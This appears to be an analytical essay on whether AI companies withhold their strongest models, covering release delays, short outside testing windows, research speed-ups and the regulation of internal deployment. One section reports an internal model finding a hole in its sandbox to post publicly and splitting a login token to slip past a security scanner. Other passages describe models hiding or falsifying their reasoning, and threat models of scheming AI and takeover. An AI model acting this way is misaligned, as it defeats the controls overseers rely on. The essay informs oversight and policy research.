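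Safety concerns could also keep the strongest models inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones.

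The opposing forecast is that companies will release their strongest models, because no company can keep the technology private by itself. If Anthropic withholds a model, OpenAI or Google can sell something equivalent within months, and developers of open-weight models follow a few months later. Withholding works only if all the leading companies do it, and each would gain customers by being the first to stop. For example, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in early September, while OpenAI was explaining why it would limit GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos that addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and investors wanted to see growth.

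Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers in 2025, and half of those who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models for themselves. The disagreement is mostly about how much a model speeds up research. A company that withholds a model with a large speed-up pulls further ahead of its rivals every month, until none can offer customers an equivalent and the company is no longer under pressure to release it. If the speed-up is small, rivals catch up and the company has lost sales without gaining a lasting lead.

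Companies could also keep a model private and sell what it produces. Some of Mills's sources favour giving outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. According to *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, people inside OpenAI have considered making its coding tool, Codex, the only way to use its models. Customers would then get many of the benefits, but OpenAI would decide which uses to support.

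### What companies have disclosed about unreleased models

Companies sometimes describe work done by a model that nobody else can use. The table shows five cases from 2026 and what became of each model.

| Model | First known date | What the company disclosed | When customers got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | Staff began using it | Selected organisations after 42 days; the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, after 105 days |
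| OpenAI's long-running model | May 20 | It had disproved a conjecture from 1946 | Not identified with any product |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | August 14 | Staff were using it heavily | No plans for release |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | October 6 | It had produced 722 papers | Not by late November |
| A research version of Claude | November 20 | An Anthropic mathematician had used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Not by late November |

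OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it said that Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and SiliconANGLE reported that these included several posed by Erdős. Astra may therefore be the May model or a descendant of it, but the similarity doesn't prove this. If it is the same model, outsiders first used it at least 106 days after OpenAI announced the proof.

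Neither the 105 days for the Mythos line nor the possible 106 days for Astra is long by past standards. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before announcing it. The Mythos interval starts on the day staff began using the model, but the Astra interval starts when OpenAI publicised a result, so the true wait for Astra was longer.

A delay in days is a poor measure of how much better the internal model is. Anthropic has published some test scores for Model 2, which 吕 (2026) reported in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. On 449 real research and development problems from inside Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85%. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than its successor, Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points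 on this test may not mean much.

Model 2 was also about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a wide margin of error. The best reasoning models had been gaining around 14 points a year on the public index. If the two scales are similar, 1.5 points is only five or six weeks of progress at that rate.

The mathematical results suggest a larger gap between released and unreleased models, but they don't measure it. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's 722 papers came from a model the company had not released. No one outside OpenAI knows how many problems the model failed to solve or how much computing it used. A released model might have proved some of the same theorems if someone had paid to run it for as long.

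This evidence is very limited. It comes from a handful of cases at two companies, which chose what to disclose, and only one case includes the date of first internal use. Mills's sources were anonymous. The companies also had a financial reason to let investors believe they had stronger models than they had released, and 吕 interpreted Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2, two months before its expected share sale, as partly serving that purpose. It is safe to conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models than they sell, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether the gap has grown since 2023.

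### How long outside testers have a model before launch

Outside testers usually get a model only shortly before its public launch, so their early access may tell them little about how far the companies' internal models are ahead of public ones. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published testing dates. The table shows those for the main language models, including several from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves.

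| Model | Launch | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts recruited by OpenAI | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before launch |
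| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for AI companies lists at least 20 business days of testing, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks. Most of these testers had far less. Apollo Research received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

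The list may contain errors, because its author compiled it with Claude's help and spot-checked the results. It also leaves out models whose developers disclosed no dates, so it may not be typical. The short outside tests mean that outsiders usually see a nearly finished product for a few days, after the staff may have used earlier versions for weeks, though they don't show that the company did little testing of its own. A company has less reason to invite outside testers at all if it never plans to launch the model.

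### Why the distance matters more when models do research

The owner of a private model that does AI research can use it to help build its successor, so the value of having it first may grow over time. If the model only answers questions, its owner gains a better assistant but not this growing advantage.

Anthropic has published figures on how much of this work its models do. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

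Writing most of the code doesn't make research proportionally faster, because people still have to choose experiments, wait for chips and interpret results. If a share s of the work took no time at all and the rest went no faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

If Claude's 26% were a share of working time, doing all of it instantly would make Anthropic only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, a model would have to do half the work instantly, or do less than half and help people do the rest faster.

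Anthropic's own assessments are consistent with a modest effect. In April it concluded that human research, rather than help from AI, explained why Mythos Preview was so much better than earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos didn't dramatically change the risk from automated research, but it was less sure of this than it had been for any previous model. Staff had at first credited Mythos with several large research advances of its own, but those claims did not hold up, according to a passage from the system card in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. By August, 吕 reported, Anthropic believed that AI had noticeably accelerated its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at two years of progress in one.

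METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February argument about these risks for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it can do all of it. The review covered models only up to Opus 4.6, so it provides no outside check on the company's claims about Mythos.

Google DeepMind has given different impressions of how much AI speeds up its own research. Decrypt reported in October that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen steadily. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's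 recent gains. The October statement is stronger evidence because it came with measurements, while the later one was a remark in an interview. But Google released two new flagship models between the two statements, and its experience may have changed.

If AI research speeds up, the public could fall further behind company staff even if the delay before each release stays the same. Suppose the public always gets a model four months after the company's staff. If models improve by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public model is about 4.7 points behind. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the same delay leaves it about 9.3 points behind.

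### The worry about models nobody outside can see

Stix and colleagues argue that a model used inside a company can be more dangerous than the same model sold to customers. Researchers there often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permissions that customers' models lack, such as changing the company's code or starting a training run. A company has less reason to spend money on safeguards for its own staff, because no customer will complain.

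Stix and colleagues describe two ways that keeping the strongest models inside companies could go badly. In one, a model is "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company, unaware of this, has the model write code for training its successor, or even do the safety research meant to catch such behaviour. The model could then pass its goals on to the next generation and gain control of more computing power at each step. In the other, the model does what its owners want, and a small group of people gains enormous economic and political power before governments or voters realise what it has. They think this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or suddenly.

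Both scenarios involve models more capable than those of 2025, when the primer appeared. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence about what internal models were allowed to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) has since provided some, describing how the long-running model behaved while a limited number of staff were using it.

In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve a method for training small language models, a task from a public competition, and to post its results only in the company's private chat. The competition's instructions said to post results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other competitors had already copied the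 idea, including Claude Opus 4.7, a rival's model that an outside company was testing on the same competition.

In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login token to reach other systems' private answers. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It explained this openly to the user and in its written reasoning. Together, the two incidents show that a persistent model can get around controls that examine one action at a time, though neither resembles a secret plot.

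Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning may also become less reliable. In tests that asked models to control what they wrote in their reasoning, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Huxiu. Some insiders told Mills that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it. The test result is stronger evidence than these anonymous accounts, but it doesn't measure how often models use this ability.

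Companies also make ordinary mistakes with internal tools. 吕 reported that a setting intended only for internal use at Anthropic accidentally switched off a classifier that blocks dangerous biological information. The classifier stayed off from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 outside contractors, who exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. The setting also turned off record-keeping, which helps explain why nobody noticed for almost a year. Anthropic later found no evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from known flaws in its models' goals is more likely to come from the company's own use of the models than from customers' use.

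### What the law requires for a model that is never released

Most AI regulation applies when a company puts a product on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what American and European rules required for internal use as of January 2026. California's SB 53 came into force that month, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The European rules considered are the EU's AI Act and the code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with it.

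| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed report on a model | Only when outsiders get access | Only when outsiders get access | Only when the model goes on the market |
| Risks from internal use | Published safety framework must cover them; confidential summary every quarter | Same as California | Company assesses risks throughout the model's life and describes its process in general terms |
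| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Report even if the company never releases the model |
| Other ways to learn of a problem | Legal protection for some employees who report dangers | Developers must register every two years | Regulators can request more documents |

These rules cover more than people often assume, but Kwon and Casper find three gaps. The scope of the rules is unclear. Both states require a company to review its risk assessment before using a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. In Europe, the AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using a model to develop commercial products shouldn't qualify, though nobody has tested this reading.

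The rules are also written for products that change little after assessment. A company might assess an internal model in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March it could be considerably more capable. If the company classified every change as minor, it wouldn't have to report anything until the next quarterly summary.

Finally, regulators depend on companies to tell them which internal models exist. Officials can learn about a model on sale from complaints, news stories and independent tests, but they have none of these for an internal one. They can often demand more detail, but only about models they already know exist, and New York's register lists developers without listing their internal models. The quarterly summaries help, but they contain the company's conclusions without the test data, and neither state has a way to verify them.

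Anthropic's heavy use of Model 2, for example, would probably count as extensive, so California should receive confidential summaries of the risks. But SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model that no customer can use. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic decided to describe it.

### The case for keeping a model internal while testing it

Companies may still have good reason to delay releasing a model. OpenAI's normal tests had not revealed the long-running model's behaviour, which appeared only when people gave it real work. Because few people were using the model, OpenAI could pause access, study what had gone wrong and build new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model to alert the user.

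OpenAI then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. That rating may have been generous, since one of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. If it had found the same faults after a public launch, millions of users would already have had access to the model.

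The wait before a model's public release can also give defenders a head start, which Delaney and Acharya call an "adaptation buffer". This happens only if the company tells someone outside it what the model can do, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

A model kept inside a company can still act outside it or be stolen. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The long-running model reached the public internet from an internal test, and other unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Thieves may also want an unreleased model more than one they can already rent. Delaney and Acharya cite a scale of five security levels for AI companies, the highest of which is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. Google described its protection for Gemini 2.5 as consistent with level two. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally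 exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The argument for internal testing is therefore strongest when few people have access, monitoring works, and the company intends to act on what it finds. It does not support using a model at full scale across the company for a year while calling it unfinished. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic reviewed for safety before using it internally, and the review lasted 24 hours. The company later reported that using the model had exposed problems in its safety processes.

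### Signs that the distance is growing

The most direct sign that the strongest models are staying inside the companies would be a longer wait between a model's first internal use and its public release. Outsiders could track this if companies published the date of first internal use for every model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, and identified which research models later became products. They could also compare abilities if companies gave their best internal model and their best public one the same tests each quarter. If the internal model's lead widened from quarter to quarter, well beyond the margin of error, that would be hard to explain unless companies were holding back their strongest models.

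A large jump in public models after a long quiet period would suggest that companies had been holding improvements back. Frequent small steps, like those of autumn 2026, suggest the opposite. It would be stronger evidence of holding back if public models kept improving at ordinary work but fell behind at AI research, since companies have the most reason to keep that ability to themselves. Rising spending on internal research would be weaker evidence, because a company also needs more chips to train a larger model that it intends to sell.

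Mathematicians could provide an independent check by giving each new public model unsolved problems about as hard as those in OpenAI's 722 papers. They would need fresh problems because newer models' training data may include the published answers.

The forecast that the best models will stay inside the companies can soon be tested against the models that produced the autumn's mathematical results. If the public waits as long for them as it did for a Mythos-class model, counting from the day each company announced its results, OpenAI's would be available by about January 19, 2027, and Anthropic's by about March 5. A delay of a few weeks beyond those dates could have many causes, but if neither company has released an equally capable model by the end of 2027, the forecast will look much stronger.
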